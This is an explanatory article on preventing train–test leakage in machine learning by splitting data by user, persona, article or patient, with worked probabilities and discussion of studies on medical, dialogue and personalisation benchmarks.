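# Splitting data by persona, user or article to prevent leakage between training and test sets

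## How a random split lets a model recognise people and articles

Machine-learning researchers keep some of their data out of training and score the model on it afterwards to estimate how well it will do on new data. They usually choose this data at random, which works well when the examples are unrelated. But many datasets contain several messages from one person, several questions about one news article, or several dialogues in which a speaker plays the same persona (a short description of an invented character).

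In a hypothetical dataset of social-media messages, each labelled as abusive or not, one user wrote ten. A random split assigns each message to training with a probability of 80% and to the test set with a probability of 20%, so the most likely outcome for this user is eight training messages and two test messages. The model then trains on eight messages that have the same spelling habits and favourite subjects as the two test messages, and quite possibly the same label. If it classifies both test messages correctly, the score doesn't show whether it detected abuse or recognised the author.

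A row is one example in a dataset, here a message. An entity is the person, persona, dialogue, article, publisher or item that several rows come from or refer to. A group is all the rows that must go to the same side of a split, and the group identifier is the column whose value determines which rows those are. In an example from *Cross-validation*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, the identifier is the patient's ID in a table with several samples per patient. The model learns from the training set. Researchers compare versions and settings on the validation set and use the test set only for the final score. A row-level split assigns each row on its own, while a group-wise split assigns whole groups so that no group is on both sides. Leakage is training on information that would not be available in the situation the test represents.

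Row-level splitting is also the default in scikit-learn. Its standard routines for k-fold cross-validation, which cuts the data into k parts and tests on each in turn, ignore groups unless the user picks a group-aware version.

### How common the overlap is

Call the other rows of the same entity a row's siblings. Suppose an entity has m rows, and each goes to training independently with probability p. For a given test row, any one sibling misses training with probability 1 − p, and all m − 1 of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^(m−1). The test row therefore has at least one sibling in training with probability

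1 − (1 − p)^(m−1).

| Rows per entity (m) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 99.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

So at the common 80/20 division, five rows per entity are enough to make overlap practically certain. A test message by the user with ten messages has, on average, 7.2 siblings in training. (A program that draws exactly 80% of the rows, instead of tossing a weighted coin for each, gives very slightly higher figures.)

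The effect of leakage on the score depends on the share of test rows that come from users who also appear in training, and counting users can understate that share. Suppose 900 users wrote one message each and 100 users wrote fifty each. Only 10% of users have more than one message, but they wrote 5,000 of the 5,900 messages, so about 85% of test rows have another message by the same user in training.

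*Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) reports that under a random row-level split, 97% of test rows had the same port, berth and mooring date as at least one training row. Analysts sometimes lose those columns when they join several tables into one, which makes the overlap easy to miss.

### What recognition alone can score

Overlap does no harm unless the model can gain something from it. A toy example gives an idea of how much there is to gain. Let every user have one constant label, let half the users be abusive and half not, with equally many messages each, and let the text carry no other information about the label. Every test user also has messages in training. A model recognises the author of a share r of the test messages and returns the label it saw for that author; on the rest it guesses, and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

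r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2.

With r = 0.8, the model's accuracy on the row-level test is 90%, even though it is useless for finding abuse. On new users it has no earlier label to return, so its accuracy is 50%.

Real data are rarely so extreme, though some hate-speech collections come fairly close because a few accounts wrote much of the hateful material. Two changes make the toy example more realistic. If the text carries some real signal, enough for an accuracy of a on people the model does not recognise, the row-level score becomes r + (1 − r)a and the overstatement is r(1 − a). With r = 0.8, the overstatement is 40 points when a is 50% but only 8 points when a is 90%, so hard tasks have the most room for inflation. If the text instead carries no signal but users vary, so that a user's usual label is right for only a share q of their messages, the score is rq + (1 − r)/2. With r = 0.8,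 that is 74% when q is 0.8 and 50% when q is 0.5, where recognising the author gains nothing.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, ran an experiment much like the toy example on real data. They took smartphone voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease and shuffled the diagnoses between people. All of one person's recordings still had the same label, but the label no longer had anything to do with the disease. They split the recordings at random, trained a classifier, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 22 people, each of whom had made at least 100 recordings, the AUCs for the shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The AUC with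 the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the classifier was mostly identifying people and had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's. On a screen-tapping task, also with 22 people, the true diagnoses did clearly better than most shuffles, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease.

The shuffled scores fell when Chaibub Neto and colleagues used larger sets of people, up to 240 for voice. They attributed the drop to the difficulty of telling more people apart. That is plausible, but the larger sets also included people with as few as ten recordings, which left less data to recognise each person by, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

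Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, used recordings of brain activity from 63 people, 33 of them with major depression. They trained a classifier only to tell the people apart, without giving it any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it predicted. This gave an AUC of 1.000 for depression. An ordinary diagnostic classifier scored 0.9996 when they split the two-second segments at random and 0.939 when they kept all of each person's segments on the same side of the split. The drop is modest because these recordings seem to carry much information about the diagnosis, which corresponds to a high a in the toy example.

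The leaking score also looked more dependable, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 over ten repeats, against 0.045 for the split by person. Repeating a row-level split doesn't protect against leakage, because each repeat has the same people on both sides, so the scores are consistent but measure the wrong quantity. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make this point in general terms in *Model validation in machine learning*. They add that 600 segments from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people.

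### Shared text is a separate route

With the entity shortcut described so far, a model predicts the label by recognising which entity a row comes from, even if the rows have no sentences in common. A random split also lets the model match text when the same or nearly the same wording appears in both the training and test sets.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series datasets, checks separately for duplicates and shared sources. It finds duplicates by comparing a hash (a short code computed from the exact values) of every series in training and test. It then uses the documentation and the released data to check whether the same subject, device or recording session contributed to both sets. Where there is no evidence either way, the audit marks the split as unknown.

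Checking for duplicates and splitting by group catch different leaks, so both are needed. If a user writes ten messages on ten subjects, a duplicate check finds nothing, but a model may still recognise the user when the messages are split between training and test. If two newspapers print the same agency story, a split by publisher may put one copy in each set. Multiple questions about a single article often create both problems, because each row repeats the article's text.

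*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) evaluated models on purchase records, in which the same item descriptions recur often. A split that let identical descriptions fall on both sides overstated accuracy in all 24 comparisons with trained word-based models, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The size of the overstatement depended heavily on the model, so there is no standard figure to subtract from a published result. On one dataset, keeping identical descriptions on the same side lowered the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training row, by 8.6 points, and that of DistilBERT, a small language model, by 3.4. Near-duplicates and shared brand names still appeared on both sides of the corrected split, so the comparison measures only the effect of exact repetition.

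### When the overlap does harm

The entity shortcut inflates a score only if the model can recognise the entity from the input, the entity's rows share information about the label, and the test is meant to measure performance on new entities.

A model can recognise people without a name or an ID. Sometimes the ID is enough by itself. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, their report on winning a 2008 data-mining contest, Perlich, Melville and colleagues list predictive information in the patient identifier among the most important parts of their solution. But deleting the ID column does not solve the problem. *Ignoring inter-user variance*, a worked example with movement-sensor data from 36 people, removes the user column before training. Accuracy in recognising activities is 0.778 with everybody's rows mixed and 0.734 when the test person is absent from training. A shortage of training data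 does not explain the drop, since leaving out one person in 36 removes less data on average than the tenth held out in the mixed test.

The same example shows that a person's data can share information about the label even when the label varies. Each person performs several activities, and their particular way of moving during each one carries over. Similarly, in text, a user's sarcasm might always take the same form, so knowing the user would help in reading a message even though the label changes from one message to the next.

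*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) formalises the argument for radio recordings of drones, where every segment of a recording has the same label. The overstatement is large when the true task is hard and a model can identify the recording from a segment. In a simulation with eight recordings per class, the best achievable accuracy on new recordings was about 0.65. As Shulman strengthened a meaningless fingerprint in each recording, the row-level score of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) rose from 0.63 to 1.00, while the group-wise score fell from 0.62 to 0.49. The fingerprints had obscured a weak but real signal, so they made the model itself worse as well as inflating its row-level score.

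With the fingerprint held fixed at a fairly strong level, going from 2 recordings per class to 32 lowered the row-level score only from 0.999 to 0.972. A large number of users therefore offers little reassurance about leakage, at least when each user is easy to recognise.

The remaining condition is the purpose of the test. If the model will serve only people whose earlier messages it has seen, recognising them is part of the task, and a test that includes known users may be appropriate. Whoever splits the data needs to decide beforehand which case applies.

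### Where this sits among other kinds of leakage

Shachar Kaufman and colleagues gave the general account of leakage in a 2011 conference paper and its 2012 journal version, *Leakage in data mining*. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target, the quantity to predict, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Which information is legitimate depends on the model's purpose, so they ask for that purpose to be stated explicitly. Their remedy, a "learn-predict separation", keeps the data for learning apart from the data for prediction. They intended the account to cover cases that earlier writing had handled badly, including data whose rows are not independent.

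Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

- Training and test data are not cleanly separate. There is no test set at all, preprocessing or feature selection uses both sets, or the dataset contains duplicates.
- The model uses features it should not have, such as a stand-in for the outcome.
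- The test set does not come from the distribution that the claim is about. It contains data from before the training period, its rows are not independent of the training rows, or it is a biased sample.

Shared text is a form of duplication, and the entity shortcut is a form of non-independence. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between the training and test sets as leakage if the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. Other sources distinguish duplication and non-independence less sharply. *Data Leakage*, a guide from the DataEval software project, treats near-duplicates and shared units as one phenomenon at two levels, and *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, puts them in a single item. Combining them is reasonable in a checklist, but anyone repairing a dataset still has to look for both.

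The 2022 preprint of Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, a number that still circulates. The 2023 article counted 294, also in 17 fields. In May 2024, the total on Princeton University's project page of the same name rose to 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews and re-analyses.

Only part of that total concerns overlap between entities. Eleven of the 41 entries list non-independence. Eight of these, covering 108 papers, list no other error, while the other three cover 188 more papers and list other errors too. Some of the dependence is between items such as related proteins, not between rows from one person. However, Kapoor and Narayanan regard their tally as a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, and in a later essay, *Scientists should use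 AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suspect it is a vast underestimate. Most of the fields are medical, and none of the entries is a survey of dialogue, social-media or news data.

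## Deciding which entities must be new in the test

Overlap between training and test data can be leakage or legitimate information, depending on how the model will be used. Suppose a company trains an abuse detector on messages from its own forum. If it plans to sell the detector to other forums, the authors there will be new, and a test on authors from the training set is likely to overstate the accuracy customers will get. If it will only use the detector on its own forum, most messages will come from people who have posted before, and a test on new authors alone will probably understate the accuracy. The company therefore has to choose the split based on the claim it wants the score to support.

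### What each claim allows

If the claim is that a model works for new users, the training set can't contain any of the test users' rows. Other entities, such as articles, can still appear in both sets, since a new user may well comment on an article that earlier users discussed. New users can also arrive with a history. For example, an email assistant might read a person's old emails on the day they sign up. If the deployed system will have that history, the model can also have it as input during the test.

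If the claim is about a known user's later behaviour, the training set should include that user's earlier rows and exclude only the later ones. A row-level split fails here too, because it can put a user's March message in the test set and their April messages in the training set. Other users' later rows can also leak information, especially in click data, where an article's popularity changes from day to day.

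If the test is meant to show that a model works on new articles, all the questions, comments or clicks about one article must be on the same side of the split. The same readers can appear on both sides if the model will serve readers who are already in its training data. If the readers will also be new, the split has to separate both articles and readers, which is harder and usually means dropping some rows.

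If the claim is that a model can play new personas, all dialogues in which someone plays a given persona must go in the same set. The test input can still include a new persona's description, since the model needs it to play the part. A weaker claim, that the model can handle new dialogues with known personas, only requires all turns of each dialogue to be in the same set. If the claim is only about later turns of a dialogue, its earlier turns can be in the training data.

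### The dispute over medical data

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis. In diagnosis, the model is used on new patients, so each person's records should stay on one side of the split. In prognosis, it predicts the later condition of a patient whose earlier records were in its training data, so researchers can divide each patient's records by time. Saeb and colleagues call a row-level split "record-wise" and a split by person "subject-wise", terms also used in health-care guides such as *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*. They complained that many studies made claims about diagnosis after testing with a record-wise split.

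Saeb and colleagues gave a hypothetical example with four people who each walk at a constant speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Because the groups overlap, they put the accuracy with a split by person at roughly 50%. With ten records per person and a row-level split, accuracy is 100%, because the training records already show, for example, that the only person who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

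To see when this happens, they simulated people with ten features per record. The value of a feature was

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε,

where β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a personal offset that stays the same in all of one person's records, v is noise that changes from record to record, and ε is a small term that everybody shares. They fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, varied b and c between 0 and 2, and generated 100 records for each of 4 to 32 people. Then they trained random forests to pick out the patients' records and measured the true error on ten further simulated people.

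Splitting by person gave error estimates close to the true errors, while splitting by row gave estimates that were much too low. With few people, larger personal offsets made new people far harder to diagnose but barely changed the row-level estimate. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, but the row-level split still underestimated the error.

The real data in the paper came from 30 people who carried a smartphone during six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. When Saeb and colleagues split the data by row, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people and folds. With a split by person, the error was 27% for two people and two folds, 9% for 30 people and two folds, and about 7% for 30 people and 30 folds. The labels are activities rather than diagnoses, so the information shared between training and test rows was presumably each person's way of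 moving, as in *Ignoring inter-user variance*.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, leaving out any that trained a separate model for each person. Of these, 28 split the data by row and 34 by person. Among the 47 papers with a usable accuracy figure, the median error was 5.60% with a row-level split and 13.00% with a split by person. The papers covered different conditions and devices, so the split may not explain all of that difference. The median numbers of citations were close, at 9.0 and 10.5, so a row-level split does not seem to have reduced a paper's citations much.

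*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains the views of two reviewers of the Saeb paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's group. Little agreed that models can exploit identity but doubted that splitting by person was the solution. His theoretical argument uses a mixture model, which generates each record independently by picking a person and then drawing from that person's distribution. The records cluster by person, but they are still independent draws from one overall distribution, which is what a random split requires. Splitting by person breaks this condition because the training and test sets then have different distributions. In speech data from people with Parkinson's disease, Little showed a feature whose distribution for each person differed significantly from that of the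 others, although successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

The mathematics is right for a model that will be used on people already in the data, since future records drawn from the same mixture come from those people. A clinic's next patient is someone new. The model has to handle the difference between that patient and the training set, so including this difference is not a flaw in the test. One could let the mixture cover the whole population, but then hundreds of records from each of 30 people would not be independent draws from it.

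Little's point about underfitting is harder to dismiss. Leaving a person out of training can remove a pattern that nobody else shows. The model then gets worse, and part of the gap between the two scores reflects missing data instead of recognition. The 27% error for two people could have arisen this way, because a model trained on one person would probably do badly on another even if recognition played no part in the row-level score. Saeb and colleagues' activity data cannot separate the two explanations, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues did so for their voice recordings by shuffling the diagnoses, since only recognition could then have produced the high scores.

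Little also warned that a split by person can be falsely reassuring. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age, and it will do equally well on new people from the same study. He advised trying both splits, treating an unexpected gap between their results as a sign that the model may be using identity, and fixing that problem at its source.

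Varoquaux agreed with Saeb's group on diagnosis and put the rule in statistical terms. Let Z be the person a record comes from. The error for new people is an average over Z, so all of a person's data must be in either the training set or the test set. The error for a person with a known past is conditional on Z, so both sets must include that person's data, with the later measurements in the test set. The same reasoning applies to larger units. To find out whether a diagnosis from brain images carried over between sites, he and his co-workers left whole sites out of the training data. He also recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data over leaving out one sample at a time, because very small test sets measure the error poorly.

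In their reply, Saeb's group argued that splitting a small dataset by row could let someone "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They added that a row-level split is also wrong for prognosis, because it puts a patient's later records in the training set. They urged anyone who wants to diagnose disease to avoid it.

The exchange settles that each person's data should stay on one side of the split when the claim is about new people. Little's objections do not overturn that, but they show that the gap between the two scores is not a pure measure of leakage, and that a good score on new people from one study does not guarantee a good score elsewhere.

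Studies still differ in whether they test on new people. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review, describes two studies that pooled all participants' observations and split them at random, one that held out whole participants, and one that did not report whether its folds kept participants apart. Another study trained a separate model for each participant, so it intentionally used the same person's data for training and testing. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, also from 2026, found k-fold cross-validation in 30.9% of studies and leave-one-subject-out validation in 8.79%. K-fold cross-validation can split data by row or by group, so these figures do not show how many studies had the same people in both training and test sets.

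### Benchmarks with two divisions

In personalisation research, models are meant to use what they know about the user. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of seven tasks in which a language model has to write or classify as a particular person would, for example by tagging films or writing email subject lines. Each row has an input, the user's real output, and a profile of other items from the same user.

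LaMP has two data splits. The user-based split places each user in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so it measures personalisation for users who were absent from training. For the time-based split, Salemi and colleagues sorted each user's items by date, put the oldest in the user's profile and used later ones for training, validation and test, in that order. This split measures personalisation for the later behaviour of known users.

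The names "user-based" and "time-based" can both mislead. The new users in the user-based division all have histories, with profiles that average 159 items in the film-tagging task. Salemi and colleagues also chose the test items at random and put each user's other items in the profile, so a profile can contain items from after the test item. This is a problem if the claim is about what a system could have done at the time, but not if the claim is that a model can imitate someone from a sample of their work. The time-based division orders items within each user and has no single cut-off date, so one user's training row can be later than another user's test row. It is closer to a leave-last-out split, where each user's last item is the test row.

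Training on the same users may have raised one model's score on the citation task, in which a model has to decide which of two papers an author cited and guessing gives 50%. Salemi and colleagues trained FlanT5-base, a small language model, on this task. Without profiles, it scored 51.8% in the user-based test and 62.8% in the time-based test, even though the time-based training set was smaller. The time-based test doesn't seem easier in itself, because two other models with no training on the task scored between 50.2% and 54.1% without profiles, and neither did better on the time-based test. Quite possibly FlanT5-base had learned something about the authors from their earlier papers. With profiles and tuned retrieval, the advantage disappeared, and FlanT5-base scored 73.4% in the user-based test and 71.4% in the time-based test.

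*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the scheme to longer texts. The table shows its results for ROUGE-L, which scores a generated text by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with the real one. Both models could use texts from the profile. LLaMA2 was not trained on the benchmark, while FlanT5-base was trained separately on each division's training set.

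| Task | LLaMA2, user-based | LLaMA2, time-based | FlanT5-base, user-based | FlanT5-base, time-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.228 |
| Reddit posts | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Product reviews | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 0.133 |
| Emails | 0.299 | 0.256 | 0.279 | 0.358 |

(The FlanT5-base figures are for two retrieved texts, chosen by the retrieval model Contriever. The LLaMA2 figures use the retrieval settings that did best on validation data. The Reddit posts have no dates, so their "time-based" division is a random division of known users' posts.)

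The user-based and time-based splits give similar scores except on emails, where LLaMA2 did better in the user-based test and FlanT5-base did better in the time-based test.

LLaMA2's gap between the user-based and time-based tests probably comes from the profiles. Without them it scored 0.111 in the user-based test and 0.116 in the time-based test, so the emails seem about equally hard. The user-based profiles are larger, averaging 86 emails compared with 59 in the time-based profiles, and can include emails written after the test email.

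Even without a profile, FlanT5-base did better in the time-based test, at 0.194 against 0.138. As in the citation task, training on the same people's earlier work seems to have helped. The scores don't show whether the model learned how these people write or memorised text that they repeat, such as signatures.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the two test sets do not contain the same rows. The email data come from 279 people. Kumar and colleagues assigned about 15% of them to the user-based test, so its 823 emails come from about 40 people, while the 818 emails in the time-based test could come from any of the 279. In LaMP's film-tagging task, the user-based test has 870 rows and the time-based test has 1,557. All the results are also from single runs. The difference between the two scores therefore does not measure leakage. A clean comparison would keep the test rows fixed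 and change only whether the same users' earlier rows are in the training set.

Researchers have used both user-based and time-based divisions from the start. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) uses the user-based one because it focuses on new users, and *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) uses the time-based one to study the effect of recent items. The choice still varies. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports results on the validation sets of LaMP's time-based division, because the organisers hold back the test sets. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, also use six LaMP tasks, but they test on different users from those in the shared training.

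A LaMP score therefore means little unless the paper names the division, and scores from different divisions do not belong in one ranking.

Sui and colleagues also show that one system can need two rules. They train the shared part of their model on one set of users. For each new user, they adjust only eight numbers, using examples from that user's history, and test on held-out items. Using the history to set these numbers is legitimate because a deployed system would also have it. Using it to train the shared part would be leakage, because they claim that this part works for people who were not in its training data.

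### From intended use to group identifier

| Intended use | Group identifier | What the model may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Classify messages from new users | User ID | Other users' messages about the same articles |
| Personalise for new users who supply a history | User ID | The test user's earlier items, but not in shared training |
| Predict what known users do later | None for users; divide by time | The user's earlier rows |
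| Answer questions about new articles | Article ID | Known readers and publishers, if it will go on serving them |
| Play new personas | Persona ID | The persona's description, as input |
| Play known personas in new dialogues | Dialogue ID | Other dialogues with the same persona |
| Work at new hospitals or on new publishers' articles | Hospital or publisher ID | Data from other hospitals or publishers |
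| Serve new users and new articles together | User ID and article ID | Rows that share neither with the test |

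## Building the groups when identifiers are nested, shared or missing

A group-wise split needs exactly one group identifier per row. Many rows have several candidates. For example, a line of dialogue usually has both a dialogue ID and a speaker ID. Other rows have two identifiers of the same kind, such as the IDs of a dialogue's two speakers, and some have no usable identifier.

### Nested identifiers

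Two identifiers are nested if each value of the finer one belongs to only one value of the coarser one. For example, a window (a short run of consecutive turns) belongs to one dialogue, and dialogues are nested within speakers if each dialogue has only one human speaker. A sentence belongs to one article, and an article usually belongs to one publisher.

When identifiers are nested, grouping by the coarser one also keeps each finer group together. If all of a speaker's rows are on one side of the split, so are all of that speaker's dialogues and the windows cut from them. Grouping by dialogue can still put two dialogues by one speaker on opposite sides. *TrafficInstruct* (2026), a dataset of network traffic, states the grouping rule as g(x) = g(y) ⟹ s(x) = s(y), where g(x) is the recording session that row x comes from and s(x) is the set it goes to. Individual connections and time windows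 go wherever their session goes. Apps and devices can recur across sets, so the test supports claims only about new sessions.

The rule is easiest to follow if the split comes before any processing that turns one row into several. *When History Lies* (2026), a study of AI models that call software tools during long dialogues, assigns each original dialogue to a set before generating misleading versions of it, so every version goes in the same set as its original.

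A coarser identifier produces fewer groups. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a collection of brain-tumour scans with 3,064 images from only 233 patients. Holding out a tenth of the images would put about 306 in the test set, but holding out a tenth of the patients leaves only 23 people to test on, and the score will depend a good deal on who they are.

Identifiers are nested only if each fine value occurs with a single coarse value, which is worth checking with a count. For example, articles are not nested within publishers if two newspapers print the same agency report.

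### Rows with two identifiers

When a dialogue has two speakers, splitting by one speaker's ID can leave the other speaker in both the training and test sets. To avoid this, *LibriConvo* (2025) grouped its 830 speakers before allocating its 1,496 simulated conversations.

The general method treats speakers as points and dialogues as links between them. All the speakers that one can reach from a given speaker by following links form a connected component. They belong in one group, together with their dialogues. Take six speakers and five dialogues:

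| Dialogue | Speakers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben |
| 2 | Ben and Carla |
| 3 | Ana and Carla |
| 4 | David and Emma |
| 5 | Emma and Farid |

At first, each speaker is a group of one. Dialogue 1 joins Ana and Ben, and dialogue 2 adds Carla. Dialogue 3 changes nothing, because Ana and Carla are already in the same group. Dialogue 4 joins David and Emma, and dialogue 5 adds Farid. The result is two groups, one with three dialogues and one with two. David and Farid have never spoken to each other, but they must belong in the same group because Emma has spoken to both.

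Now suppose Carla and David also have a dialogue. This dialogue links the two groups into one that contains all six speakers, so no split can use every dialogue and keep each speaker on one side. Even without this dialogue, two groups were too few for separate training, validation and test sets.

Programs usually do the merging with a routine called union–find. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) applies it to 6,791 document pairs, each matching a suspected plagiarism with a possible source. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) merges any two corporate families that share a company or a standardised name, since the same company can be a subsidiary in one family and a parent in another.

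### When one group takes over

A few links per person are enough to produce a giant group in large datasets too. If an organiser pairs people at random and each takes part in c dialogues on average, a giant group forms once c exceeds 1. In a large population, the share S of people in it satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS),

which gives 58% when c is 1.5, 80% when c is 2 and 94% when c is 3.

Real pairings can link fewer people into one group than random pairing would. *Dyadformer* (2021) uses 145 recorded sessions between pairs of people, with 134 participants averaging about 2.2 sessions each. Random pairing would put roughly 84% of the participants in one group, but these sessions divide into three sets with no shared participants, and the largest set has 74% of the people.

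Connected components can also be too large to use as groups without repair. Araz, Lizarraga and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification*, collected about 173,000 records of one track sampling another, covering 170,000 tracks. When they split the records at random, 54% of the test tracks also appeared in training or validation. Grouping by connected component did not immediately solve this overlap, because one component contained 94,000 tracks, linked through a few heavily sampled songs such as "Amen, Brother" by the Winstons.

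Araz and colleagues broke up the giant component by removing tracks in it that sampled more than one other track, along with any tracks this left without links. This removed 23% of the tracks and, by their before-and-after counts, 47% of the sampling records. Some of the new components descend from the same removed tracks, so the researchers call the result leakage-aware rather than leakage-free.

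One way to split dialogues is to assign each speaker to a set, then discard every dialogue whose speakers are in different sets. If speakers are paired at random and divided 80/10/10 among training, validation and test, 64% of the dialogues go to training, 1% each go to validation and test, and the remaining 34% are discarded.

That loss of data may explain a compromise by Fu, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancing Personality Recognition in Dialogue by Data Augmentation*. They predicted personality scores from 14,000 Japanese dialogues among 233 speakers, an average of 120 dialogues per speaker. When the input was only one speaker's lines, no speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. Doing the same "proved challenging" when the input included both speakers' lines, so they separated only the speakers who started the dialogues and predicted only those speakers' personalities.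 If speakers were paired at random, separating both would have left about 140 test dialogues.

A test speaker can therefore appear in training as somebody else's partner. The training data then includes that speaker's lines, but labelled with the other person's personality, so the model cannot just memorise the right answer. Recognising the speaker might still help if people tended to talk to others like themselves. Splitting by role is reasonable here because the label describes one speaker. If the label described the whole dialogue, for example whether it was friendly, familiar partners would be a more serious problem.

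*Candor-LR* (Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cuts 1,656 video calls into short single-speaker clips and reserves for the test set people who took part in only one call. This keeps the test speakers out of training, though people who made only one call may differ from regular participants. Of the 44 validation speakers, 33 also appear in training, so the validation score mostly measures performance on familiar speakers, while the test score measures performance on new ones.

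The easiest solution is to reserve entities for validation and testing before collecting the data. *NAP^2* (2024) reports that PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of dialogues between people playing invented characters, reserved 100 of its 1,155 personas for validation and another 100 for testing. Organisers can do the same with participants by assigning each to a set at recruitment and pairing people only within sets. *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a collection of filmed conversations among more than 4,000 people, let participants return for up to 10 sessions, or 30 in the improvised part. This created cliques of people who had met each other, so splitting the data by participant in effect meant splitting it by clique.

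### Missing identifiers

Sometimes a missing identifier exists in an earlier release of the data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* matches images in a popular collection of brain scans to their original source, which still has patient IDs. It found matches for 201 test images (12.6% of the test set), and 95.5% of the matched images had another image of the same patient in the training set.

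When the identifier is unrecoverable, a substitute can split one person into two groups, so that person can appear in both the training and test sets. It can also combine two people into one group. The resulting groups are larger than necessary, which makes the data harder to divide but does not cause leakage.

Bayerl, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Dataset Partitioning on Dysfluency Detection Systems*, inferred speakers from their voices. They used SEP-28k, a dataset of about 28,000 three-second clips from 385 episodes of eight podcasts about stuttering, labelled for features such as repeated words. Each clip has a podcast name and an episode number but no speaker. Splitting by podcast name could still put the same speaker in both the training and test sets, because one woman hosts two of the podcasts, which together supply 46% of the clips.

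Bayerl and colleagues first looked up how many people spoke in each episode. They used a speaker-recognition model to turn each clip into 192 numbers describing the voice, and reduced these to four. They then clustered each episode's clips with K-means, a standard method that groups nearby points. To find the host, they also clustered all of a podcast's clips, assumed the largest cluster was the host, and looked for the closest match in each episode.

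To judge the labels, they used the silhouette score,

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a clip's average distance to the other clips in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 suggests that the clip is in the right cluster, and a score near 0 means it could belong to either. The average was 0.46. Of the episodes with several speakers, 76.7% met the mildest set of quality thresholds and 20.5% met the strictest. Bayerl and colleagues used the least restrictive criteria for their own splits, to keep all the data, and acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. For example, the host of one podcast may be a guest on another.

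The speaker labels, though imperfect, showed that four hosts speak in 59% of the clips, which makes a balanced split by speaker very difficult. They also made it possible to compare splits using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. For repeated words, a standard classifier scored 0.51 when the split ignored speakers, 0.42 on a subset without the four hosts and with no speaker overlap, and 0.41 when each test used a podcast left out of training. For prolonged sounds, the corresponding scores were 0.46, 0.44 and 0.48, so separating speakers did not always lower them. The amount of training data also varied between these tests.

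Text can also substitute for a missing identifier. *OdysSim* (2026) combines about 60 datasets for training models to simulate people, and many rows begin with a description of the person. The splitting program removes the person's goals from the description and looks for words about occupation, traits, demographics and style of speech. It treats rows with the same set of words as the same character and uses a hash of that set to assign them to a side of the split. This was possible for 47 datasets. Another 16 had too few different profiles, or none, and were split by row.

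Some sources, such as public chatbot logs, had no descriptions, so a language model wrote one for each side of each conversation. Two conversations by the same user can therefore get different descriptions, as can the two rows made from a single conversation, one for each side. The published rule has no step that keeps these rows together.

A recording date or session is another possible substitute for a missing speaker ID. In *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022) had Swahili recordings without speaker IDs and held out one recording date at a time. This separates speakers only if nobody recorded on more than one date.

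Their results are also evidence against relying on a single held-out speaker. When they held out each speaker in turn in three other languages, word error rate, the usual measure of transcription mistakes, differed between the best and worst speaker by 13 to 55 percentage points, depending on the language. The average over speakers was close to that of random splits, so they recommend random splits when data are scarce. The averages may be close because a speaker's identity reveals little about the words spoken. Where identity predicts the label, holding out each speaker in turn is safer than splitting randomly.

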